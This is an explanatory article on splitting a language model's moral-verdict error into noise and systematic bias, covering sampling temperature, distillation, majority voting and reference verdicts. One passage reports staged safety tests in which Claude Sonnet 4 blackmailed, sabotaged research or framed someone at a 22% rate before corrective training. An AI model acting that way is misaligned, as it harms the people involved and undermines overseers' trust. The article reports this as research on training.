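# Noise reduction and correction of systematic error in moral judgment distilled from a language model

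## What are noise and systematic error in a model's moral verdicts?

Language models such as Claude and GPT can answer moral questions, and their answers can be used to train another model. The model that supplies the answers is the generator, and the model that learns from them is the student. A verdict is an answer to a moral case, reduced where possible to one of a few options such as yes or no. Students sometimes score higher than their generators. Part of this gain may come from reducing noise, the random variation in the generator's verdicts, and part from correcting systematic error, the mistakes the generator makes every time.

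Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave a range of models the following case in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*. Two patients need a kidney and only one is available. The patients are alike in every relevant respect, except that Patient B used to smoke, which can damage the kidneys. B stopped after the diagnosis and has the same prospects as Patient A. Would it be unfair to give the kidney to A because B smoked? Suppose a model gets this question ten times, each in a fresh conversation, and answers "unfair" seven times and "fair" three times.

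The seven-to-three split is invented, but variation of that size is common. Hosseini and colleagues ran each model in ten separate sessions per version of the case and asked for ratings on five- or seven-point scales. For the median model, the most common rating made up between 63% and 84% of the answers, depending on the question. These figures are only roughly comparable to the seven-to-three split, because answers can differ slightly on a seven-point scale but not in a choice between two words.

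### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and starts again. A setting called temperature rescales the probabilities before the draw. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) explains that a low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, while a high one makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn.

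Suppose the model must answer the kidney question with a single word, and gives "unfair" a probability of 0.7 and "fair" 0.3. At temperature 1 the software uses these probabilities unchanged, so ten draws will give roughly seven "unfair" and three "fair". At temperature 0.5 the probability of "unfair" rises to about 0.84, and at temperature 2 it drops to about 0.60. At temperature 0 the software takes the likeliest token, so the answer is always "unfair". The process is more complicated when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the software then draws hundreds of tokens before the verdict, and an early word can change the whole argument.

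A little randomness remains at temperature 0, although *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) describes that setting as removing randomness entirely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes this residue, which comes from the machinery, from the randomness that designers add on purpose, and *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) proposes a way to measure it. The residue arises largely because servers process requests in batches of varying size, and the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. A different order can change the result slightly, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Experimenters also cannot always choose the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any value that the user supplies.

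A single answer is therefore a poor guide to a model's view. The modal verdict, the answer the model would give most often over unlimited samples, is more informative. In the kidney example it is probably "unfair", but ten samples leave some doubt, because a model that answers "unfair" half the time would still give that answer seven or more times in about one in six sets of ten.

### Training one model on another's verdicts

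Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a comparatively small set of examples. It adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make each example's answer more probable after its question. When another model supplied the answers, researchers call this distillation, and they usually call that model the teacher and the one being trained the student. The student can learn from the teacher's full probabilities if the developer has access to them, and otherwise from text sampled from the teacher.

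The ten kidney answers give the student seven training examples that say "unfair" and three that say "fair". A student that fits these examples perfectly gives "unfair" a probability of 70% on this case, the same as the generator does. At temperature 1 it answers "unfair" about 70% of the time, and at temperature 0 it answers "unfair" every time. If "unfair" is the right verdict, the student's accuracy on the case at temperature 0 is 100%, compared with 70% for the sampled generator. If "fair" is right, its accuracy is zero, compared with 30%. The generator would also answer "unfair" every time at temperature 0, so the change in accuracy doesn't reflect a better understanding of the case.

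Real training sets contain thousands of cases, and the student's earlier training also affects its verdicts. Its odds on any given case can therefore be better or worse than the generator's.

Developers train on model-written verdicts mainly because human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect. A model can write tens of thousands of dilemmas with answers, in whatever format the training needs. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said in January 2026 that Claude constructs many kinds of training data from its constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic intends it to have. The data include responses in line with those values and rankings of possible responses, and Anthropic can use all of it to train later versions of Claude.

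*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes one such data set, made at Anthropic. In each conversation, a user asks for advice about a situation in which they could reach a reasonable goal by violating norms or getting around oversight. Claude wrote the user's request, reviewed it, drafted a reply, and then rewrote the reply using the relevant section of the constitution. Each training example is longer than a yes or no, but it includes a moral verdict on what the user should do.

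### Two kinds of error

The terms "noise" and "bias" come from statistics. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, popularized them in a 2021 book on human judgment. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from that book, describes hypothetical teams of five friends at a shooting range, where the members of each team share a rifle and fire one shot each. One team is biased, with shots that land close together but well away from the bull's-eye, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. Another is noisy, with shots scattered widely around the centre, and a team can also be both biased and noisy.

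The same writers also use the example of a bathroom scale, in an essay that Wladawsky-Berger (2021) quotes. A scale that reads too high on average is biased, and one that shows different weights when someone steps on it several times in quick succession is noisy. The scale is a better analogy for a language model than the rifle because it involves one instrument measuring the same thing many times.

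Noise is variation in a generator's moral verdicts on the same case, across repeated samples or other changes that should make no difference. Systematic error is the gap between the generator's average or most frequent verdict and a reference verdict, which is the answer used to measure error. Taking more samples does not remove this gap. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that bias is the average of error, noise is its variability, and the two are equivalent in the mathematics of accuracy. In other words, both contribute to total error, and reducing either one improves accuracy.

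An experimenter has to judge, and state, which changes "ought to make no difference" to a verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses dilemmas from a Reddit forum. In one, the narrator's girlfriend, who gets anxious from caffeine, asks for an Earl Grey, and the narrator questions whether she should have it. Three of four models found no one at fault. When the researchers replaced the closing question, whether the narrator was in the wrong, with the statement "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed the narrator. The events had not changed, so one can count the reversal as noise. But a reader might also take the narrator's self-assurance as a small piece of evidence about how the conversation went, in which case some change in the verdict is reasonable. Repeatedly sampling verdicts on identical text avoids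 this problem.

Noise is easier to measure than bias because measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate this with shooting targets seen from the back, where the bull's-eye is hidden. The scatter of the shots is as plain as from the front, but nobody can tell which of the tight clusters is on target. Similarly, anyone can see that the ten kidney answers split seven to three. Calling "unfair" a systematic error requires a reference verdict, and people disagree about whether moral questions have a true answer to supply it.

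The kidney study found such a gap. Asked who should get the kidney, 67.6% of the human participants chose Patient A, the non-smoker. Models that reason at length before answering chose A only 9.4% of the time and other models 24.7%, and most models chose a random draw in nearly every session. Measured against the human majority, this is a large systematic error with very little noise. Hosseini and colleagues describe the gap but decline to call it a mistake, because there is no consensus that past behaviour should count in such decisions. Someone who thinks both patients deserve an equal chance would say the humans were in error.

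### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Noise in institutions with many human judges has several sources. In *Noise*, a short summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein describe two judges who each sentence the same ten offenders. Level noise arises if one judge is harsher on average. Occasion noise arises if the same judge sentences differently when tired or in a hurry. Pattern noise, which they say is often the largest of the three, arises if the judges rank the ten cases differently, for example because the harsher judge is lenient with some defendants and the more lenient one is stern with repeat offenders. Accounts differ on how these types relate. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the scheme to radiation oncology, counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise, and a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books calls the remainder stable pattern noise.

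Sibony and Sunstein also call algorithms noise-free, reasoning that the same inputs should produce the same outputs. This is false for a sampled language model, as the ten kidney answers illustrate. Repeatedly sampling a single model produces a counterpart of occasion noise, caused by the random draw of tokens rather than by mood and fatigue.

Level noise and stable pattern noise are differences between judges, so detecting them requires comparing at least two models. Hosseini and colleagues' results contain both. Llama 4 Scout differed from most other models in general level. It gave the kidney to Patient A almost every time and never chose the random draw, which most other models nearly always chose. Claude Haiku 4.5, with extended reasoning switched off, seems to show pattern noise. It chose the random draw in every kidney and lung cancer trial but favoured the non-smoker in 85% of hip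 surgery trials.

If Haiku is the only model, its unusual treatment of hip patients is a consistent feature of its verdicts rather than noise. What counts as level or pattern noise in a panel of models therefore becomes, in a single model, part of its systematic error wherever it departs from the reference verdict. Pooling verdicts from several models can cancel some of this error, but it will remain however many samples are pooled from Haiku alone.

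The stable differences between models also appear to be larger than the random variation within one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva put 2,939 everyday dilemmas to four models at temperature 0.4, with five possible verdicts. Over three runs, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict every time in 96.1% of cases, and DeepSeek V3, the least consistent of the four, in 86.6%. Any two models agreed on only 63% to 77% of cases. This comparison overstates the disagreement within a model, since three runs have more chances to diverge than two. A higher temperature would presumably narrow the difference.

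### Steadier, or right where the generator was wrong?

Two students trained on the same generator's verdicts could each score five points above it on the same moral test for different reasons. The first gives the generator's most common verdict on every case, without its occasional lapses. The second lapses about as often as the generator did, but gives the right verdict on some cases that the generator got wrong ten times out of ten. The first student has reduced noise and the second has corrected systematic error, so a higher score alone doesn't show which has happened.

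This matters to anyone who hopes that synthetic data (training data written by models) can teach better judgment than its source has. The first student's gain could have been achieved without any training, by giving the generator each case many times and taking the majority answer. This baseline is called the averaged generator. Removing noise can't raise accuracy above this baseline, and a third model trained on the first student's verdicts would have hardly any noise left to remove. Successive models can keep improving in judgment by learning from one another only if they make gains like the second student's.

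Where the generator favors the wrong verdict, a steadier student is right less often. Collins, in *Noise*, a chapter on human decision-making, observes that a biased judge with little noise is always wrong, whereas a biased and noisy one is occasionally right by luck. If "fair" is the right verdict on the kidney, the generator was right three times in ten and the steady student never is. Someone who consults the student also no longer sees the three dissenting answers, which were a sign that the verdict was shaky.

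Even a large improvement can be hard to attribute to either less noise or less systematic error. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the advice conversations, the rate at which it misbehaved in three staged tests (blackmail, sabotaging research, framing someone for a crime) fell from 22% to about 1%. Claude Sonnet 4 had also written the conversations, so the student misbehaved far less than its teacher. But without the final rewriting step, which brought in the constitution, the rate was 19%, so nearly all of the gain depended on that step. Because the constitution came from outside the generator's unaided verdicts, it is probably fairer to compare the student with Claude working from that text.

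## How is a generator's error divided into the two parts?

Suppose a generator answers a moral case with yes or no and gives the reference verdict with probability p. Its expected error on the case is the chance that a single sampled verdict is wrong, which is 1 − p. Simple algebra splits this error into a systematic part and a random part.

Score a verdict 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Over many samples the generator's average score is p, while a perfect generator would score 1 every time. A single verdict with score Y falls short of perfection by 1 − Y, and this shortfall is the sum of two distances:

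1 − Y = (1 − p) + (p − Y)

The distance 1 − p, from a perfect score down to the generator's average, is the same for every sample. The distance p − Y, from the average to this particular verdict, is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and it averages to zero. Now square both sides and average over samples. The left side becomes 1 − p, because squaring a 0 or a 1 leaves it unchanged. On the right, the product of the two distances averages to zero and drops out, which leaves

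1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (1 − p)² is the squared bias and p(1 − p) is the variance, the usual statistical measure of noise.

The generator answers "unfair" to the kidney question 70% of the time. If "unfair" is the reference verdict, p is 0.7, and the error of 0.30 consists of 0.09 squared bias and 0.21 variance. If "fair" is the reference verdict, p is 0.3, and the error of 0.70 consists of 0.49 squared bias and 0.21 variance. The variance is the same in both cases because swapping p and 1 − p does not change p(1 − p).

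### A set of 100 cases

In an invented set of 100 yes/no cases, the generator is right with probability 0.9 on 50 cases, 0.6 on 20, 0.3 on 20 and 0.05 on the last 10. For each group, multiplying the formula by the number of cases gives the expected number of errors and its two parts.

| Cases | Chance of being right | Expected errors | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
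| 20 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 14.0 | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| All 100 | 0.635 | 36.5 | 22.5 | 14.0 |

If the generator answers each case once, its expected accuracy is 63.5%. Of the 36.5 points of error, about 22.5 are squared bias and 14.0 are variance. Most of the squared bias (18.8 points) comes from the 30 cases the generator usually gets wrong, and most of the variance (9.3 points) comes from the 70 it usually gets right.

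### The share of error that is variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this kind of split to ask whether AI models fail consistently or erratically. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance summed over all questions divided by the error summed over all questions. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if all of its error is inconsistency. For the 100 cases it is 14.0 / 36.5, or 38%.

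On a single yes/no case, the ratio is p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p, where p is the probability that the generator is right. The error is 90% variance for a generator that is right nine times in ten, and 30% variance for one that is right three times in ten. Because the ratio rises with accuracy on the case, a high value can describe a good generator as well as an erratic one. Comparing two generators therefore also requires their total error.

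For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mostly use a different version of the split, which suits a model that reports probabilities rather than a bare verdict. The error in a single run is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. It is zero if the model was certain and right, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The split relies on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

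average of −log f(correct answer) = KL(y ‖ f̄) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f)

Here f is the set of probabilities from one run, and y assigns probability 1 to the correct answer. The  summary of all the runs, f̄, is found by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities, exponentiating the results and rescaling them to add up to 1. The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance.

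Suppose a generator gives the reference verdict a probability of 0.9 in one run and 0.5 in another. With natural logarithms, the two errors are 0.105 and 0.693, which average 0.399. The summary f̄ gives the reference verdict a probability of 0.75 (an ordinary average would give 0.70). The bias is −log 0.75, or 0.288. The variance is the remaining 0.112, which is 28% of the average error.

The KL version gives odd results for bare verdicts. A bare "no" gives "yes" a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so Hägele and colleagues add a tiny constant (10⁻¹²) to every probability before taking logarithms. With that constant, f̄ puts nearly all its weight on the modal verdict. The bias then almost vanishes on the 70 cases where the modal verdict is right, and the ratio for the whole set is 53% instead of 38%, from the same generator and the same samples. Hägele and colleagues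 found the same trends with the different versions in their experiments, but levels from different versions are not comparable. For yes/no verdicts, the squared-error version is easier to interpret, and they use it for coding tasks, where each unit test passes or fails.

They further divide the bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. If a generator always refuses to blame the narrator of a dilemma, its samples don't show whether training failed to teach what the developers rewarded or the developers rewarded the wrong thing.

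### One fixed model or many retrained ones

The older literature on bias and variance averages over training sets. In *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Domingos considers a learning algorithm that produces a different model from each training set, and variance is how much the prediction for a given example changes across these models. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model and average over the randomness in its inputs and outputs.

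The two approaches can give opposite results. A developer might train the same generator five times on different samples of data and run each copy at temperature 0. On some case, three copies might always answer "yes", which is right, and two always answer "no". Averaged over the five copies, p is 0.6 and the variance is 0.24. But someone who has only one of the two mistaken copies will find a squared bias of 1 and no variance, because that copy never changes its answer.

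The fixed-model version is usually the relevant one for distillation, because the student normally learns from one finished generator and inherits whatever that generator's training happened to produce. Classical variance still arises among students, because two students trained on different samples of the same generator's verdicts can give different verdicts.

Domingos also includes a third term, for variation in the correct answer itself. Hägele and colleagues set it to zero, which is reasonable for science questions with an answer key. Moral cases often have reference verdicts from several people who disagree. If a share t of the raters say "unfair" and the generator says "unfair" with probability g, the chance that a random rater and a random sample disagree is

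t(1 − t) + (t − g)² + g(1 − g)

If t and g are both 0.7, the bias is zero, but the rater and the generator still disagree 42% of the time. Half of that disagreement comes from variation among the raters and half from variation in the generator's answers. If the experimenter replaces the raters with their majority verdict, "unfair", the variance among raters disappears and the same generator has an error of 0.30, of which 0.09 is squared bias.

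### Why noise sometimes helps

Most tests of moral judgment mark each verdict right or wrong, so unlike squared error, they give no credit for being nearly right on average. The averaged generator's majority verdict is also either right or wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a way to split the error under this kind of scoring. The paper studies models that train on the majority answer among their own samples, in mathematics and other subjects with known answers, but the algebra applies to any question with two options.

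Let B be 1 if the modal verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. Take a majority vote over m samples, with m odd to avoid ties, and let V be the chance that this sampled majority differs from the modal verdict. If the modal verdict is right, the vote is wrong exactly when it misses the mode, so its error U equals V. If the modal verdict is wrong, the vote is right exactly when it misses the mode, because only one other answer exists, so U equals 1 − V. One formula covers both situations:

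U = B + (1 − 2B)V

The factor in front of V is +1 when B is 0, so noise adds errors, and −1 when B is 1, so noise removes them.

The modal verdict is wrong on 30 of the 100 cases. With a single sample per case (m = 1), the generator departs from the modal verdict an average of 13 times on the 70 cases where that verdict is right, which adds 13 errors. It also departs an average of 6.5 times on the 30 cases where the modal verdict is wrong, which removes 6.5 errors. The total is 30 + 13 − 6.5 = 36.5 errors, the same as before.

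With unlimited samples per case, V falls to zero and the averaged generator makes 30 errors, for an accuracy of 70%. Averaging therefore gains 6.5 points, less than half of the 14.0 points of variance in the squared-error split. An averaged generator that reported its probabilities instead of a verdict would gain the full 14.0 points, cutting its squared error from 36.5 to 22.5. Where p is 0.3, it would report a 30% chance of the right verdict, for a squared error of 0.49. A majority vote on the same case gives the wrong verdict, for an error of 1. The variance therefore overstates how much accuracy averaging adds, and on some sets averaging lowers accuracy. If the set contained only the 30 cases with a wrong modal verdict, accuracy would fall from about 22% to zero.

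Accuracy also rises slowly as samples are added. A majority of three samples scores about 66.0% on the 100 cases, a majority of 11 about 66.6% and a majority of 101 about 69.6%. Wang and colleagues prove that V is at most exp(−2m(p − ½)²). By this bound, cases with p at 0.6 need four times as many samples as cases with p at 0.3 to become equally steady, because 0.6 is closer to an even split. Over the first dozen samples, voting removes correct answers that single samples gave by chance on the 0.3 cases almost as fast as it adds correct answers on the others. A majority of 11 is right on a 0.3 case about 8% of the time, compared with 30% for a single sample.

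Domingos had derived the same formula for classifiers in general, and pointed out that variance does less harm under right-or-wrong scoring than under squared error. Earlier definitions had included the minus sign in the variance itself, so the variance could be negative. Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, treated this as a defect and proposed a purely additive split to avoid it. In Domingos's version, the variance stays positive and only its effect on the error changes sign. This convention seems more useful here because it separates how much the generator varies from whether that variation increases the error.

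Noise helps less when there are more than two options, because a verdict that differs from a wrong mode may also be wrong. Suppose a generator chooses among three verdicts and gives one wrong verdict 60% of the time, another wrong verdict 30% and the right one 10%. Its verdict differs from the mode in 40% of samples, but only a quarter of those samples are right. In the Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, which offered five verdicts, noise would usually turn a wrong verdict into the right one less often than in a yes/no test.

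Right-or-wrong scoring also makes the split sensitive to small changes in p near a tie. If p drops from 0.51 to 0.49, B jumps from 0 to 1, while the squared bias only rises from 0.24 to 0.26. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), a work on fairness in classification, describes how the estimated majority can flip in such cases, and defines variance in a way that doesn't require a majority. Many moral dilemmas are hard because the considerations are balanced, so near ties could be common, and it is safer to report p itself for them.

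### What the average is taken over

So far, the average in each of these formulas has covered repeated samples on identical text. An experimenter can also average over different wordings of a case, different orders of the answer options, mirrored frames, or personas that the prompt tells the model to adopt. The choice of what to average over changes how much of the error counts as noise and how much as systematic error, even when the verdicts stay the same.

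Suppose a generator gives the reference verdict with probability 0.9 under one wording of a case and 0.3 under another. One can divide the error into its two parts for each wording and average the results, or pool the verdicts from both wordings and divide the error once.

| | Error | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A (p = 0.9) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Wording B (p = 0.3) | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
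| Average of the two splits | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Verdicts pooled first (p = 0.6) | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The total error is 0.40 both ways, but pooling moves 0.09 from squared bias to variance. That amount is the variance of p across the two wordings, and the same holds for any number of equally weighted wordings. If p_w is the chance of the reference verdict under wording w, and p̄ is the average of these chances, then

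average of (1 − p_w)² = (1 − p̄)² + variance of p_w across wordings

The choice affects majority votes too. A majority vote over a thousand samples will almost certainly be wrong if they all use wording B, and almost certainly right if they are spread evenly over both wordings. An error that looks systematic under one wording can therefore disappear when the averaging covers more wordings. Averaging over more wordings can also create an error. If three wordings give the right verdict with probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the most common verdict is right under the first two wordings but wrong when all three are pooled equally.

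Level noise among human judges can likewise count as noise or bias, depending on which judgments are considered. In an example from *Precision in the Face of Noise*, one radiation oncologist consistently outlines larger targets than another. The difference is noise across the department but bias for a patient who sees only the first oncologist.

Mirrored frames are two versions of one case in which doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes, and they show how large the shift can be. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) constructed 218 such pairs in *OMIT the Action*. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer that is now suffering on the road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first frame, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether the driver will have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is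 whether the driver will stop the friend. Answering "no" leaves the deer suffering in the first frame and lets it die quickly in the second.

Suppose the reference verdict is that the deer should die quickly, and the generator always answers "no" to both questions. It is always wrong in the first frame, with a squared bias of 1 and no variance, and always right in the second. Averaged over the two frames, the error is 0.5, all of it bias. If one pools the frames first, the error is still 0.5, but it consists of 0.25 squared bias and 0.25 variance because the generator reaches the right outcome half the time. To pool the frames, the experimenter must record which outcome each answer supports, since the answers themselves are always "no" and would show no variation.

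Lee and colleagues tested eight models, most of them small or no longer current. Gemma 3 12B answered "no" in both frames in 55.0% of scenarios and "yes" in both in 0.9%. The corresponding rates were 11.0% and 4.6% for Llama 3.1 70B, and 6.3% and 22.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that gives the same answer in both frames is wrong in exactly one of them, whatever the reference outcome is, so Gemma's error is at least 28%. This assumes that the right outcome is the same in both frames, which someone who sees a moral difference between killing and letting die may deny. The figure also overstates Gemma's error on ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios likely to reveal the effect. Averaged over the eight models, the rate of answering "no" in both frames was about 30% on the selected scenarios and 17% on a random sample from the full pool.

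Some of these double answers could come from sampling noise, since each model gave only one pair of answers per scenario. But noise alone would produce about as many double "yes" as double "no". For example, a generator that favours the quick death 70% of the time in both frames, with independent samples, would give a double "yes" in 21% of pairs and a double "no" in another 21%. Gemma's 55.0% against 0.9% is too lopsided for noise alone, so most of the difference must be an effect of the frame.

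Temperature 0 removes nearly all sampling noise but leaves these other sources of variation in place. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) describes tests in which models chose between two options, or neither, after researchers made superficial changes to the text. The locally run models always took the most likely token, yet a Llama model changed about 12% of its choices when they added casual filler words to the text. These choices were not moral verdicts, but the same thing can happen with any kind of question.

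Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, points out that running a model that grades short answers repeatedly on one prompt measures only the randomness of sampling. Zhu simulated a grader that always gives the same score under a given wording of its instructions. Repeating the prompt would make this grader look perfectly reliable, but comparing three wordings recovered, on average, the variation built into the simulation. In a small pilot with real answers, the model's scores were identical in two runs, which left open how much they would change with the wording.

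Reported shares of variance are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was averaged over. Hägele and colleagues took 30 samples for each science and general-knowledge question, three under each of ten sets of worked examples, so their variance includes the effect of the examples. For questions about AI safety, they took 30 samples of one unchanged prompt. This choice may explain part of any difference between the two sets of results. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends separating the sources of variance, using a neutral persona, at least three paraphrases of each prompt and repeated samples.

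Personas are an extreme example. *Stable Personas* (2026), a study of models simulating people, found that the assigned persona accounted for about 92% of the variance in the simulated people's self-reported scores, the wording of the prompt for less than 1%, and differences between repeated conversations for about 7%. The researchers had designed the personas to differ, so the 92% is hardly noise, but it would become noise for someone who pooled the personas to get one answer. To choose their scenarios, Lee and colleagues asked a model to answer as a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of moral philosopher, and kept a scenario only if at least two of the five consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Pooling those five would produce variance on every scenario in the set, even at temperature 0.

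When a generator writes training data, the relevant averaging set is everything that varied during the writing. If a developer uses one template for every case and always lists "yes" first, any tendency to choose the first option enters the data as bias. If the template and the order vary randomly between samples, the same tendency enters as variance, and a majority vote over the samples can remove some of it.

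## What can count as a systematic moral error when people disagree?

An experimenter can estimate a generator's variance from its verdicts alone, without knowing the right answers. Suppose the generator gets the same yes/no case twice, in separate conversations, and says "yes" with probability g each time. The two answers differ with probability 2g(1 − g), which is twice the variance. On the 100 cases, two rounds of answers would disagree on about 28, and half of 28 gives the 14.0 points of variance calculated earlier.

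Squared bias can't be calculated without a reference verdict. In the kidney example, the same seven-to-three split meant a squared bias of 0.09 or 0.49, depending on that verdict. Based only on how often the generator gave each answer to the 100 cases, the total squared bias could be anywhere from 5.5 points (if every modal verdict is right) to 66.5 (if every one is wrong). The actual figure is 22.5. More samples would make the frequencies more precise but wouldn't narrow that range.

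Consistency also doesn't show whether the generator's answers are right. Its answers split 95 to 5 on the ten cases where it does worst and 90 to 10 on the 50 where it does best, so the worst cases look more reliable. Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong majority generally can't be identified without outside supervision, because a decisive wrong answer looks just like a decisive right one. Their training method therefore tries only to limit the harm from sampling variation. An answer key could provide outside supervision for their mathematics questions, but disputed moral questions have no such key.

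Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein acknowledge a related limit in *Noise*. In their "error equation", total error is squared bias plus squared noise. According to Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, they write on page 67 that the equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", since error presupposes a true value. Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021) objects that criminal sentencing, one of the book's main examples, is this kind of judgment. Kahneman and colleagues still consider noise undesirable when a judgment involves a trade-off between values, but the equation can't justify that view.

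The algebra for moral verdicts works with any reference verdict, but it only measures distance from that reference. Whether that distance is a moral error depends on the justification for treating the reference as right.

### Where a reference verdict can come from

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that moral benchmarks have drawn on moral theories such as utilitarianism, a philosopher's ten rules of common morality, crowdsourced judgments and Reddit votes. Most evaluations check whether models match human judgments, as Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar note in *Beyond Verdicts*.

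The safest reference is near-universal agreement. If a generator consistently approved of torturing a dog for fun, hardly anyone would object to calling that an error. But capable models rarely fail such cases. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 benchmark questions, few of them moral. Every generative model gave the same answer on 8% of the questions. Most of those answers were correct, and a large share of those questions concerned safety. A test made up of such cases has little error to separate into noise and systematic error, and is a poor measure of how models handle harder cases. Agreement can also be wrong. John Kay (2021), in a *Book Review* of *Noise*, gives the example of burning witches, which people once accepted and now reject on moral and scientific grounds.

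If a generator's judgments differ from the majority or mean of a human sample, that supports the claim that the generator departs from that population's views. Nearly a third of the participants in the kidney study disagreed with the majority, and a sample from another country might have a different majority view. Kay sees no reason to give the average judge's sentence special weight. He points out that the mean minimises error only because *Noise* defines error by squared deviations. On a rating scale, the mean can also be an answer that nobody gave. If half the raters choose 1 and half choose 7, the mean is 4.

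It is also becoming harder to know who answered a survey. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 30% and 90% of responses on online survey platforms may be inauthentic or fraudulent, and one study in which language models were involved in up to 45% of submissions. The estimates vary too widely to apply to any particular survey, but contamination of 3–7% can be enough to distort results.

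A panel of experts can give reasons for its verdicts, which makes the verdicts easier to check, but experts still disagree and make mistakes. Professional philosophers wrote the scoring criteria for MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark of moral reasoning. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) checked all 11,450 criteria against the benchmark's own instruction that each should reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 proposed rewrites of the criteria that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the rewrites. This process changed 44% of all the criteria. Without any change in their answers, the mean score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 out of 100, which removed nearly two-thirds of their apparent shortfall.

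Some of that rise may have come from the criteria becoming broader, and so easier for any model to meet, rather than better. Even the small Gemma 3 4B reached 89.0. The two models that rewrote the criteria were also scored, but they don't seem to have favoured themselves in particular, since their scores rose by 19.6 and 17.3 points, close to the average of 18.4. The criteria also concern reasoning rather than verdicts, so the effect may differ in size for a panel that only answers yes or no.

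A written specification, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, supports the narrower claim that the generator departs from what its developers asked for. Someone who rejects the specification can still accept a measurement of that departure. The specification gives no reference verdict on cases it doesn't address, or where its principles conflict or its terms are vague. *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?* (Marmor, 2004) describes teachers who encourage a troubled student by exaggerating the student's talents. At some point the exaggeration becomes dishonest, but nobody can say exactly where, so a rule against dishonesty doesn't settle the borderline cases.

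More detailed rules also need a source. Kay quotes the US Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer, who said the commission that wrote the sentencing guidelines relied on past sentences because it couldn't work out a rationale when there were good arguments on opposite sides. A specification written this way partly reflects the average of past human judgments.

### Contradictions as evidence of error

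An experimenter can also look for contradictions among the generator's own answers. If two versions of a case are morally equivalent and the generator answers "unfair" to one and "fair" to the other, at least one answer is wrong, although the contradiction doesn't show which.

Contradictions also put a floor under the bias. Suppose the generator gives a certain verdict with probability a in one version and b in the other. Its squared bias, averaged over the two versions, is then at least

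((a − b) / 2)²

whichever verdict is right. This quantity is the variance of the probabilities across the two versions, and the earlier formula for pooled wordings adds it to a square that can't be negative. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the floor is 0.09. The actual squared bias may be much higher. A generator that is right only 5% of the time in both versions has a squared bias of about 0.90 and a floor of zero.

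Kilov and colleagues use this approach for a related task, listing the morally relevant features of a case. They gave eight models 1,000 cases, with and without distracting stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories. The additions often changed the number of features a model listed but had little effect on their content. Similarity between lists for the same case averaged 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases. Kilov and colleagues say that such stability is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity, because a model that produced the same generic list every time would also be stable. They rely on earlier comparisons with humans for evidence that models handle the plain cases well.

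*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring moral competence from structural conditions without a human baseline, on the grounds that a single human ground truth doesn't suit a plurality of values. But deciding that two cases are equivalent is itself a moral judgment. Kilov and colleagues had two experts check a sample of the added details for relevance, and they agreed almost completely. Agreement would be harder to reach on mirrored frames, since some people see a moral difference between acting and refraining.

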